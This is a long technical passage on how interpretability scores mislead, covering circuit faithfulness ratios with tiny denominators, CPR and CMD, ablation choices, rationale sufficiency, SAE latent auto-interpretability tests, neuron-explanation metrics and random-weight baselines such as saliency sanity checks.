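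There is some evidence that NDF measures something useful when the denominator is large. The researchers took sentences such as "The doctor said that", after which GPT-2 small strongly prefers "he" to "she", and found ten circuits for each. They then used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the circuits and set them to zero. Across 32 sentences, this reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the circuit with the highest NDF and 0.23 for the one with the lowest. They had selected sentences with a bias of more than 0.5 in probability and at least one circuit with an NDF above 0.8, so the denominators were probably large, and the experiment can't show whether NDF works when they are small.

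### Extreme scores for single inputs

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines why a circuit's score can differ so much between inputs. One of its tasks is subject–verb agreement, in which a clean input such as "The books on the table" needs a plural verb and the corrupted input needs a singular one. The denominator of F is the model's effect, which is the change in its performance between the two inputs. The paper reports unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, which is ideally 0.

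A separate circuit of about 826 connections was found in GPT-2 small for each sentence. Unfaithfulness was low for most sentences with the same structure, but it was about 20 for one of them. That sentence's score also fluctuated as the circuit grew, from 0.267 with 31 connections to about 80 at a larger size.

Sentences with extreme scores usually had a model effect close to zero. The unnormalized gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller for these sentences. In a made-up example, the model's effect is 0.5 in one sentence and the circuit misses it by 0.05. In a second sentence, the effect is 0.001 and the circuit misses it by 0.02. Dividing the gap by the effect gives an unfaithfulness of 0.1 for the first sentence and 20 for the second, although the circuit is closer to the model in the second.

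The small divisor is only part of the explanation. When the effect is larger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the minor ones hardly change. The minor connections therefore account for a larger share of the total in sentences with a small effect, and a circuit of fixed size leaves most of them out. The circuit does miss a larger share of the behaviour in these sentences, but it is a share of a small effect. The evidence that these scores are artifacts of the metric consists of rank correlations, most of which have the same sign across two small models and three tasks. In the year-comparison task, the trend in the gaps appeared only after the researchers removed the sentences with the largest effects.

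A good score on one input can be just as misleading. The unfaithfulness of 0.267 with 31 connections doesn't mean that the small circuit was better than the larger ones, because two very different functions can have the same value at one point. The paper also uses a pessimistic version, the worst unfaithfulness at that circuit size or any larger one. The same problem could affect *Query Circuits*, whose method builds ten circuits for a question and keeps the one with the highest NDF. But coincidence can't explain much of its result, because small circuits chosen this way had an average NDF of about 0.6, while the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2.

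Some bad scores reflect bad circuits. In one test, the researchers applied a circuit found for one sentence to another with a different structure. The model correctly assigned plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs, but the circuit assigned singular verbs 0.22 more. Readers can't distinguish this reversal from a harmless gap divided by a tiny denominator using the ratio alone, but they can with the raw values for the model, floor and circuit.

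### Averaging over inputs

Most studies report one score for many inputs. They can calculate F for each input and average the results, or they can add up the circuit's effects and divide by the sum of the model's effects. The two methods fail in different cases, as these made-up pairs of inputs show:

| Model effects | Circuit effects | Average of ratios | Ratio of sums | Sum of absolute gaps / sum of absolute model effects (ideal 0) |
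|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.21 | 11 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 and −0.9 | 0.5 and −0.4 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the circuit is wrong by half on both inputs, but the errors cancel and both methods give a perfect score. In the second row, an input with a very small model effect dominates the average of ratios. In the third row, the model's effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the ratio of sums has a small denominator even though neither effect is small. The last column avoids all three problems because it removes the signs before adding, and it is undefined only if every model effect is zero.

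*Demystifying Variance* recommends the ratio of sums. Methods for finding circuits usually add up the importance of each connection over all inputs, so a score based on sums matches what they are designed to find. The ratio of sums also gives less weight to inputs with small effects, where the paper considers bad scores an artifact. But it doesn't prevent cancellation. Averaging the unfaithfulness of each input would give 0.5 in the first row, which reveals the problem, but 10 in the second.

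The choice also matters for real data. For the three marketing questions, the average F is 0.63, or 0.67 after clipping. The average NDF is 0.23, and the ratio of sums is about −2.1. Three questions are too few to judge a method by, but larger samples don't necessarily make the average F stable. In *Query Circuits*, the average F over 152 astronomy questions still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew.

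A score near 1 can also hide inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's answers with the model's, separately for inputs the model got right and wrong. They calculated F from average performance, which is equivalent to a ratio of sums. The table includes two tasks, IOI and predicting the next argument name in a program's documentation.

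| Circuit | Ablation | F | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, found by an algorithm | Corrupted input | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| IOI, found by the same algorithm | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Argument names, found by hand | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |

IOI has only two possible answers here, so a circuit that answered at random would reproduce half of the model's errors, and one that was always right would reproduce none. The circuits are closer to always being right, so they explain the model's correct answers but not its errors. This barely affects F because errors are rare. In one test set, the model got 225 of 26,000 sentences wrong.

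These errors might be close decisions that any small disturbance could reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The gap between the circuit's agreement with the model on errors and on correct answers shrank or disappeared in some multiple-choice tasks, but it remained in IOI. They also restored attention heads that the manual circuit had left out, at selected positions in the sentence. This raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. At least in IOI, the circuit had therefore missed real parts of the computation, and a score that gives little weight to small effects would tend to overlook them.

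### Two measures for methods of finding circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits. For each method, it calculates F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots F against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, so 0 is ideal.

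If F stays between 0 and 1 at every size, the two measures add up to 1. Random circuits in GPT-2 small, for instance, had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. This no longer holds when F rises above 1. A method whose circuits have an F of 2 at nearly every size gets a CPR of about 2, twice that of a method that matches the model exactly. Its CMD is about 1, no better than that of a method whose circuits do nothing. If F is 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1 because the deviations cancel, but the CMD is 0.5.

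The highest CPR in the benchmark was 3.20, for IOI in Gemma-2 2B. The curve must have been 2.20 above the ideal line on average, so the CMD of these circuits was at least about 2.2. The benchmark lists a CMD of 0.04 for the same method, model and task, but that score is for different circuits. For CPR, the researchers selected the connections that raise performance most, and for CMD they selected those with the largest effect in either direction.

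Circuits selected for CPR can overshoot without being defective. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of names that appear earlier in the sentence, and a circuit without them can do better than the full model. Mueller and colleagues consider CPR suitable for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. A CPR above 1 therefore isn't evidence that a circuit is faithful. The benchmark's online ranking compresses the scores into the range from 0 to 1, without changing their order, before averaging them. A CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.96, and a CPR of 1 becomes 0.73.

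A CMD near 0 can also be misleading, because large circuits dominate the area. Half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. A method whose circuits had an F of 0 up to 5% of the connections and an F of 1 from 10% upwards would have a CMD of only 0.07, even though its small circuits explained nothing.

Both measures use F, so they depend on its denominator. If the corruption had no effect, |model − circuit| / ε would be 0 at every circuit size, giving a perfect CMD of 0. The CPR would also be 0, which is the score of a circuit that does nothing. Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally be able to do a task before anyone looks for a circuit. GPT-2 small answered only 3% of the benchmark's science questions correctly, and the results include no circuit scores for the model on those questions.

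### What the ablation tests

Even with a large denominator, F depends on how the researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- which values to put in place of the original activations
- at which positions in the text to do so
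- whether to remove the clean signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. The IOI circuit, for example, is defined by its connections, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues conclude that existing scores depend on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

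The replacement values determine what information the circuit has to supply. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across inputs. Researchers often want this because it leaves general abilities such as grammar intact, but the test fails if the answer is constant too. If every test sentence should end with "Anna", the average activations encode "Anna", and an empty circuit might complete every sentence correctly.

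The last two choices in the list combine into four tests. Suppose the corruption is ineffective and changes no activations:

| Input | Activations the researchers replace | Result that supports the circuit | Outcome if the corruption is ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted ones | Performance drops | Fails |
| Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean ones | Output matches the clean run | Passes |
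| Clean | All others, with corrupted ones | Output matches the clean run | Passes |
| Corrupted | All others, with clean ones | Output matches the corrupted run | Passes |

Only the first test exposes the problem, because the others don't require the clean and corrupted activations to have different effects. The usual faithfulness score comes from the third test. *Query Circuits* also includes the first, by measuring the NDF of everything outside the circuit. For multiple-choice questions, that NDF was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so corrupting the circuits disrupted the model's behaviour.

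A test can also be too easy because it ablates too little. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models and evaluated them in two ways. One method kept only the connections in the circuit. The other, which they describe as more common, kept all outgoing connections of any component that had at least one outgoing connection in the circuit. The second method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

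In the extreme case, the more lenient method ablates nothing. The standard graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, which start from 157 places: the input, 144 attention heads and 12 other blocks. A circuit with one arbitrary connection from each place would contain 0.5% of all connections. But the method would keep all 32,491 and compare the model with itself, so the circuit would get a perfect score.

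### Scores without a denominator

Researchers can avoid division by reporting the difference between circuit and model directly, for example as the KL divergence between their outputs, where 0 is a perfect score. This removes the extreme values, but degenerate inputs can still produce a perfect score. If the model's output is the same for the clean and corrupted inputs, even an empty circuit has zero divergence from it. Pruning by a threshold would return this empty circuit, which would look perfectly faithful and as simple as possible.

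The remedy is to also report the empty circuit's divergence. A divergence of 0.02 is impressive if the empty circuit's is 2, but meaningless if the empty circuit's is also 0.02.

Counting how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer has the same weakness. On the third marketing question, the model favoured the correct option by 0.53 without seeing the question and by 0.96 with it, so an empty circuit would have agreed with the model. The larger circuit in the table, with a performance of −0.13, chose a different answer.

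KL divergence can also be infinite. *Demystifying Variance* reports this for Pythia-160M, where rounding turned some very small probabilities into exact zeros, and leaves KL divergence out of its main results for this reason. An infinite value is at least easy to notice, unless the code skips it when averaging.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Explanations of text classifiers face a similar problem. Many consist of a rationale, which is a set of words that supposedly led to the prediction. Researchers score a rationale by deleting words and checking how the prediction changes. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define two scores:

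sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without rationale)),

where p is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. Both have an ideal value of 1. A good rationale is enough to produce the prediction, and the prediction becomes much less likely without it.

A classifier that ignores its input might always give the same class a probability of 0.9. Every difference is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so every rationale, whether carefully chosen, random or empty, has a perfect sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0. As with the four ablation tests, the problem is visible only in the score that rewards a change, because the other score treats an unchanged output as a success.

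Carton and colleagues found a similar case in a model trained to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Annotators had little to mark in harmless comments, so the rationales for this class contained less than 5% of the words on average. For one harmless comment, sufficiency was 0.971 and comprehensiveness was 0.0. Judging by sufficiency alone, the annotators would seem to have found nearly all the evidence.

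To correct for this, the researchers measure the null difference, which is how much the model's confidence depends on having any text at all:

N = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text)).

The sufficiency of an empty rationale is 1 − N, and the comprehensiveness of a rationale that contains the whole text is N. The normalized scores are therefore

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − (1 − N)) / N

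normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N,

both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If N isn't zero, an empty rationale now scores 0 on both. After normalization, sufficiency was much lower for harmless comments. In a dataset of factual claims, the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims largely disappeared, which suggests that it had come from the model's bias. In two other datasets, a difference between classes remained.

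Normalization also reintroduces a small denominator. If p is 0.99 for the full text and 0.96 for an empty one, the denominator N is 0.03. A rationale with p = 0.98 has a sufficiency of 0.99 before normalization and 0.67 after, and each change of 0.01 in the rationale's p shifts the normalized score by 0.33.

For the constant classifier, N is zero and both normalized scores are 0/0. But N is also zero for any text that makes the model less confident than an empty text does, because the formula replaces negative differences with 0. Suppose p is 0.95 for the full text, 0.97 for an empty text and 0.94 for the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is 0.01, but dividing it by zero gives infinity in NumPy, and clipping turns that into a perfect 1. If p is 0.94 for the rationale alone, sufficiency is 0.99, but the normalized version is minus infinity, which is clipped to 0. Carton and colleagues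 report N for each class, which shows where the normalized scores are likely to be unstable, but finding texts with an N of zero requires checking each text.

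## Scores that match explanations to activations

Rationales explain single predictions, but researchers also describe in words what a unit or latent responds to in general, such as "names of medicines". A dictionary can contain millions of latents, so language models usually write these descriptions. One model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Another model, the judge, then uses the description to predict where the latent is active.

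### Four tests

In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the judge predicts the latent's activation on each token of some test texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses two simpler tests. In detection, the judge decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Both tests ask yes-or-no questions, so the score can be the share of correct answers. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead scores fuzzing by balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracies on positive and negative cases.

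The intruder test needs no description. The judge typically sees four texts that activate a latent and one intruder, and must pick out the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The main argument for this approach, given in EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, is that a low score on a test that relies on a description may mean either that the description is bad or that the latent is hard to interpret.

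### Constant predictions and rare latents

In simulation scoring, the correlation is 0/0 if the judge predicts the same value for every token. This can happen when a description is too broad, such as "any text", or too narrow for the test data, such as "Icelandic recipes" when none of the texts are recipes. The average score then depends on whether the code counts such descriptions as 0 or leaves them out. A dead latent also gives 0/0, even if the judge correctly predicts zero for every token.

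Fuzzing can't measure anything if a latent is active on every token of its texts, because there are no inactive tokens to mark incorrectly. If fuzzing uses only texts that activate the latent, it also can't show that a description fits many other texts equally well.

The main problem in detection is that most latents are rarely active. The table gives different scores for the judge's answers on a latent that fires on 100 of 10,000 texts. For recall and precision, a yes counts as a positive prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

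| Judge says yes to | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No texts | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 | 0/0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| All texts | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0/0 |
| Half of the activating texts | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| All activating texts and 100 others | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A judge who always says no has an accuracy of 99%. If the latent were dead, the same judge's accuracy would be 100%, so any description of something absent from the texts would get a perfect score. A judge who always says yes has perfect recall. Balanced accuracy gives both judges 0.50, the score for guessing, but it still gives 0.995 to the description in the last row, which is twice as broad as it should be.

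### One framework for eighteen metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this kind of failure systematically. Their framework covers 18 metrics from 19 studies. It represents a unit by a list of its activations on every input, and a description by a second list giving the extent to which the concept is present in each input. Every metric computes a score from these two lists. The second list can come from human raters, a labelled dataset, a model's predictions or the prompts used to generate the inputs. The studies also differ in the inputs they use and in whether they score whole inputs, tokens or pixels.

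Researchers often test a description of a unit by showing people the images that activate the unit most strongly and asking whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, because nobody checks the images that leave the unit inactive. The method is popular partly because people have to label only a few images.

In the paper's example, a unit is active on pets, and the data consist of images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the unit and match the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is 1 only for "pet", and falls to 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

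### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start with the correct concept for a unit. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A good metric should give the altered concept a lower score. A metric passes if its score, scaled to 0–1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units.

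They ran both tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Fail with missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Fail with extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples |
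| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation on either kind of sample |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The inverse versions swap the roles of activations and labels. Mean activation difference compares a unit's average activation on inputs with and without the concept.

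Most failures come from class imbalance. If a concept is present in a fraction γ of inputs and the unit matches it perfectly, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)). For a concept in one of every 1,000 inputs, balanced accuracy falls by only 0.0005, while F1 falls by a third however rare the concept is. A threshold below 0.001 would let more metrics pass, but they would fail again on rarer concepts.

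Random labels are an artificial error, so the researchers also replaced labels with real broader categories, such as a breed with the next category up. Balanced accuracy then fell for 65% of the units in an image classifier, which was more than the 0% for random labels but still well short of 90%. F1 and Pearson correlation fell for nearly all units in both cases.

Pearson correlation passes on ordinary samples but fails on the top-and-random samples that OpenAI's researchers used for simulation. These samples combine strongly activating inputs with random ones so that even a rare latent's activations vary. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% and 25 were random. For a perfectly matched unit, an extra label can affect the score only if it falls on one of the random inputs. If the concept is present in 1% of all inputs, the chance of this is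 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%, and the score fell in 22.6% of the simulations. For a concept present in 0.1%, the figures are 2.5% and 2.7%. Researchers can still use these samples if they correct the score for oversampling strongly activating inputs.

Detection often has the same problem. Suppose a judge sees ten texts that activate the latent and ten random non-activating texts. If the description is twice as broad as it should be, as in the last row of the first table, a judge who applies it correctly still has about a 90% chance of a perfect score.

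Tests based on generated inputs tend to have the opposite problem. Researchers ask a model to produce inputs that contain a concept and treat ordinary inputs as negatives, although some of those contain the concept too. Because the labels are incomplete, these studies usually choose metrics that missing labels barely affect, and such metrics can't be used to detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining them into F1.

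Passing both tests is necessary for a reliable metric but not sufficient, so the researchers also evaluated the metrics on units with known concepts, such as the output units of image classifiers. They scored every pair of unit and concept, then used AUPRC to measure how well each metric separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. A perfect AUPRC is 1, and random scores get about 0. Pearson correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87. Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples got 0.66. This ranking is weaker evidence than the tests, because precision got 0.80, almost as much as F1 with 0.81, despite failing the missing-labels test, and because output units may differ from hidden ones.

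### How a constant misleads cosine similarity

Cosine similarity passed both tests and came second in the comparison, but a small change to the data makes it almost useless. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a model whose units represent named concepts in photographs of birds. Cosine similarity's success at separating correct from incorrect descriptions fell from 99.07% to 0.93% according to the paper's text, and from 0.90 to 0.04 according to its table. No other metric's results changed.

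If a is the list of activations and c the list of labels, cosine similarity is

Σ aᵢcᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²).

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on 100 of 10,000 texts and 0 on the rest. The unrelated concept in the table appears in half of all texts, including half of those 100 texts.

| Concept | Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity after adding 1 | Pearson correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
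| Correct, in the same 100 texts | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Unrelated, in 5,000 texts | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0 |
| In every text | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0/0 |

After the change, the unit's activations are 1 almost everywhere, so they resemble the labels of any very common concept. A concept that is present in every text, and therefore explains nothing, gets a nearly perfect score. Pearson correlation removes the constant because it subtracts each list's mean before computing cosine similarity. Metrics that use ranks or only the most active inputs don't change because the order of the activations is the same. The constant also cancels out in a mean activation difference.

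The constant doesn't have to affect what the network does, because the next layer can cancel it with its own constants. The problem should be small for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs, and larger for units with a high average activation.

### Latents with few activating texts

Many latents fire so rarely that a sample contains only a few examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs for two language models, scored a latent if at least one of 10,000 short texts activated it. Requiring ten texts would have removed 115 of 258 latents in Pythia-160M and 134 of 264 in Apertus-8B. If only one text activates a latent, that text can't be both the basis for a description and an independent test of it. The accuracy on positive cases, which makes up half of the balanced accuracy, can also only be 0 or 1.

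The intruder test has a similar problem. *Weights Read and Write Features*, which splits weight matrices into components, requires five examples and gives the judge ten trials with four examples each. There are only five ways to choose four of the five, so the ten trials repeat much of the same material. Each example is a window of 41 tokens around a position where the component fires. If all five positions were in one paragraph, the windows would overlap and the intruder would be obvious, whatever the component represented.

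Zhang and Wang's minimum of 80 sequences avoids this but excludes more latents. The choice of texts also affects which latents qualify. Only 215 of the 258 Pythia latents that fired on the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, also fired on Wikipedia.

Even with enough examples, the number of latents that count as interpretable depends on the cutoff. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model that predicts the structure of molecules, with a median of 42 trials per latent. It counts a latent as interpretable if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time. The code also records whether the judge did significantly better than guessing, a weaker criterion that 61 of 141 latents met. With 42 trials, a latent can meet this criterion with only 14 correct answers, so the judge can be wrong two-thirds of the time.

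In the same study, researchers tested whether the most stable latents were more interpretable than the least stable ones. They matched the two groups by how often the latents fired and found no difference. But there was almost no interpretability to compare, because the matching had selected latents that fire often, and almost none of these were interpretable in either group.

### Variation between corpora, samples and explainers

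Van der Ben and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a score depends on choices unrelated to the SAE. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating texts, the explainer and the wording of the description. For comparison, they tested three types of SAE. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the variance of scores in Pythia-160M.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
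|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 38% | 60% | 48% |
| Random draw of texts | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Wording of the description | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| Type of SAE | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59% for the random draw in simulation, but the conclusion is the same. If two papers use different texts, a difference between their scores is weak evidence of which SAE is better. The type of SAE mattered more in Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15% of the variance in detection, but the four other sources together still had a much larger effect.

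Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a latent can respond to one thing in prose and another in computer code. This doesn't explain the variation between random draws. For one latent, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers therefore attribute this range to the test texts rather than the descriptions.

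In Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score over about 240 latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each latent's texts had varied independently, the two means should have differed by only a few hundredths. Something that changed for all latents at once, such as a shared set of test texts, probably caused part of the difference. The 50% may therefore overstate how much random draws would matter in another study.

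Van der Ben and colleagues also calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures whether the same latents score high each time:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents).

An ICC near 1 means the scores are reliable. For simulation, the ICC was about 0 across random draws in both models. For detection, it was also low across draws (0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus) but high across different wordings of the same description (0.82 and 0.93). For fuzzing, it was only 0.24 and 0.27 across wordings, and the researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

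However, a low ICC can result from noisy scores or from little variance between latents. In Pythia, mean fuzzing scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If hardly any latents score much better than chance, the variance between them is small, and even a little noise produces a low ICC. If all latents had the same score every time, the ICC would be undefined (0/0), even though the measurement would be perfectly repeatable. Reporting the spread of scores alongside the ICC helps distinguish these cases.

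Detection was the most stable test overall, but that doesn't make it accurate. It uses yes-or-no answers on ten positive and ten negative texts, so its score has only 21 possible values, which can hide small changes. It also compares top-activating texts with random ones, so it can miss descriptions that are too broad even when its scores are stable. Van der Ben and colleagues say they studied reliability, not whether the scores measure interpretability. They recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws before comparing SAEs.

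### Intruder scores and redundancy

An intruder score gives little information about whether a dictionary contains many copies of the same latent, so *Weights Read and Write Features* adds a diversity score. For each component, the researchers list the tokens on which it fires at least twice. They then use IoU to measure the overlap between each pair of lists. The average over all pairs is 0 if no two lists share a token and 1 if all the lists are identical.

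If every component meant the same thing, the intruder would look like the other examples and the judge could only guess, so the intruder score would not be high, although they argue that it could be. The score is more likely to mislead when the set contains a few large groups of copies. Suppose 200 components consist of 20 copies each of ten clear concepts. A random intruder comes from a different concept 90% of the time, so a judge who always spots those intruders and guesses in the remaining cases scores 0.92.

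In Gemma-2-2B, the paper's own method had an intruder score of 0.62 and an average overlap of 0.03. An earlier method had an intruder score of 0.20, which is exactly chance, and an overlap of 0.44. Its intruder score may have been low partly because its components fired on the same tokens, which makes an intruder hard to recognize.

Diversity also has a degenerate case, which occurs when neither of two components fires more than once on the same token. Both lists are then empty and the overlap is 0/0. The researchers make this unlikely by leaving out very rare components, so even the rarest ones they include fire about 160 times in the sample.

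A low average overlap doesn't rule out redundancy. In the example with ten concepts, each component has only 19 copies among the other 199. If different concepts share no tokens, the average overlap is 19/199 ≈ 0.10, which looks good even though 190 of the 200 components are superfluous. The share of components with at least one near-copy would be 100%.

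## Randomly initialized networks as a baseline

Researchers usually treat a high score for a network's units, latents or circuits as evidence that training created structure there. They can test this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and repeating the whole analysis, including training any probe or autoencoder. If the random network scores as high as the trained one, the score isn't evidence of learned structure. The trained network may still have learned a great deal, but the metric hasn't detected it.

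### What a randomization keeps

There are many ways to randomize a network, and each keeps different properties of the original. One property that matters for language models is the embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token.

| What researchers randomize | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| All weights, by going back to the values before training | Architecture and input texts |
| All weights, sampled to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Also the approximate size of the weights |
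| All weights except the embeddings | Also what the model has learned about single tokens |
| The order of the weights within each layer | Architecture, inputs, the exact set of weights and the number of zeros |
| Only the layers near the output | Everything the earlier layers have learned |
| The input vectors, with new noise each time a token occurs | All the other trained weights, but not the identity of the tokens |
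| Part of an SAE | The whole trained network |

The choice of random baseline determines what a difference in scores means. A trained model could beat a fully random one because of its embeddings alone. If it also beats a random model with the same embeddings, its later layers must have contributed to the difference. The early study of modularity in pruned networks used the fourth method because sparsity alone made its networks look modular.

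In the first three rows, each token still has its own fixed vector, even if that vector is random. The texts also keep their word statistics, so a rare word is still rare and appears next to the same words. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "papers" in a model that has learned nothing about papers.

### Saliency maps

The best-known early test of this kind is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which studied image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel's importance to the classifier's decision. The paper randomized a classifier's weights block by block, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change when the learned weights are randomized.

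The simplest saliency maps show the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. These maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

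Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single 3×3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, a different set of ReLUs is on and the gradient changes, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

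Some methods passed or failed depending on how the researchers compared the maps. One of them multiplies the gradient by the input, so a black pixel, which has a value of zero, always gets a score of zero. Suppose 80% of an image is black and the gradients of the two networks are independent random numbers. Ignoring the signs of the scores gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.98 between the two maps, because both give their lowest rank to the same 80% of pixels. With the signs kept, the black pixels are in the middle of both rankings and the correlation is about 0. In the real experiments, this method's correlation also stayed high without signs, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

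Later studies questioned whether the randomization test should decide which methods to use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on tasks designed for the study. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backpropagation was better than the gradient at predicting how the output would change when they hid parts of an image. They give two reasons why a good method might do badly on the randomization test.

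The first is that the test rewards noise. A method passes if its two maps differ, and two maps of pure noise differ as much as possible. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares the maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to 0, which is the ideal value here.

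Constant patches also produce extreme values. If both patches are blank, the factor is C/C = 1 and so is the other factor in SSIM, so a large black background can make two maps look similar whatever the method. If randomization leaves the network with a constant output, its gradient map is blank while the original is not. The factor is then C / (σ_A² + C), which is close to 0 if C is small compared with the variance, so the maps look different and the method passes the randomization test.

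The second reason is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no classifier built on them can either, so a correct map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, even the output can stay similar to the original. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed would have been correct.

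Researchers can also apply the test to a metric instead of a method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tracked two quality scores while randomizing a network layer by layer from the top. Infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, rose after two or three layers. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation varies between nearly identical inputs, barely changed. A method that drew the same map for every image would get the ideal max-sensitivity score of 0.

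### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

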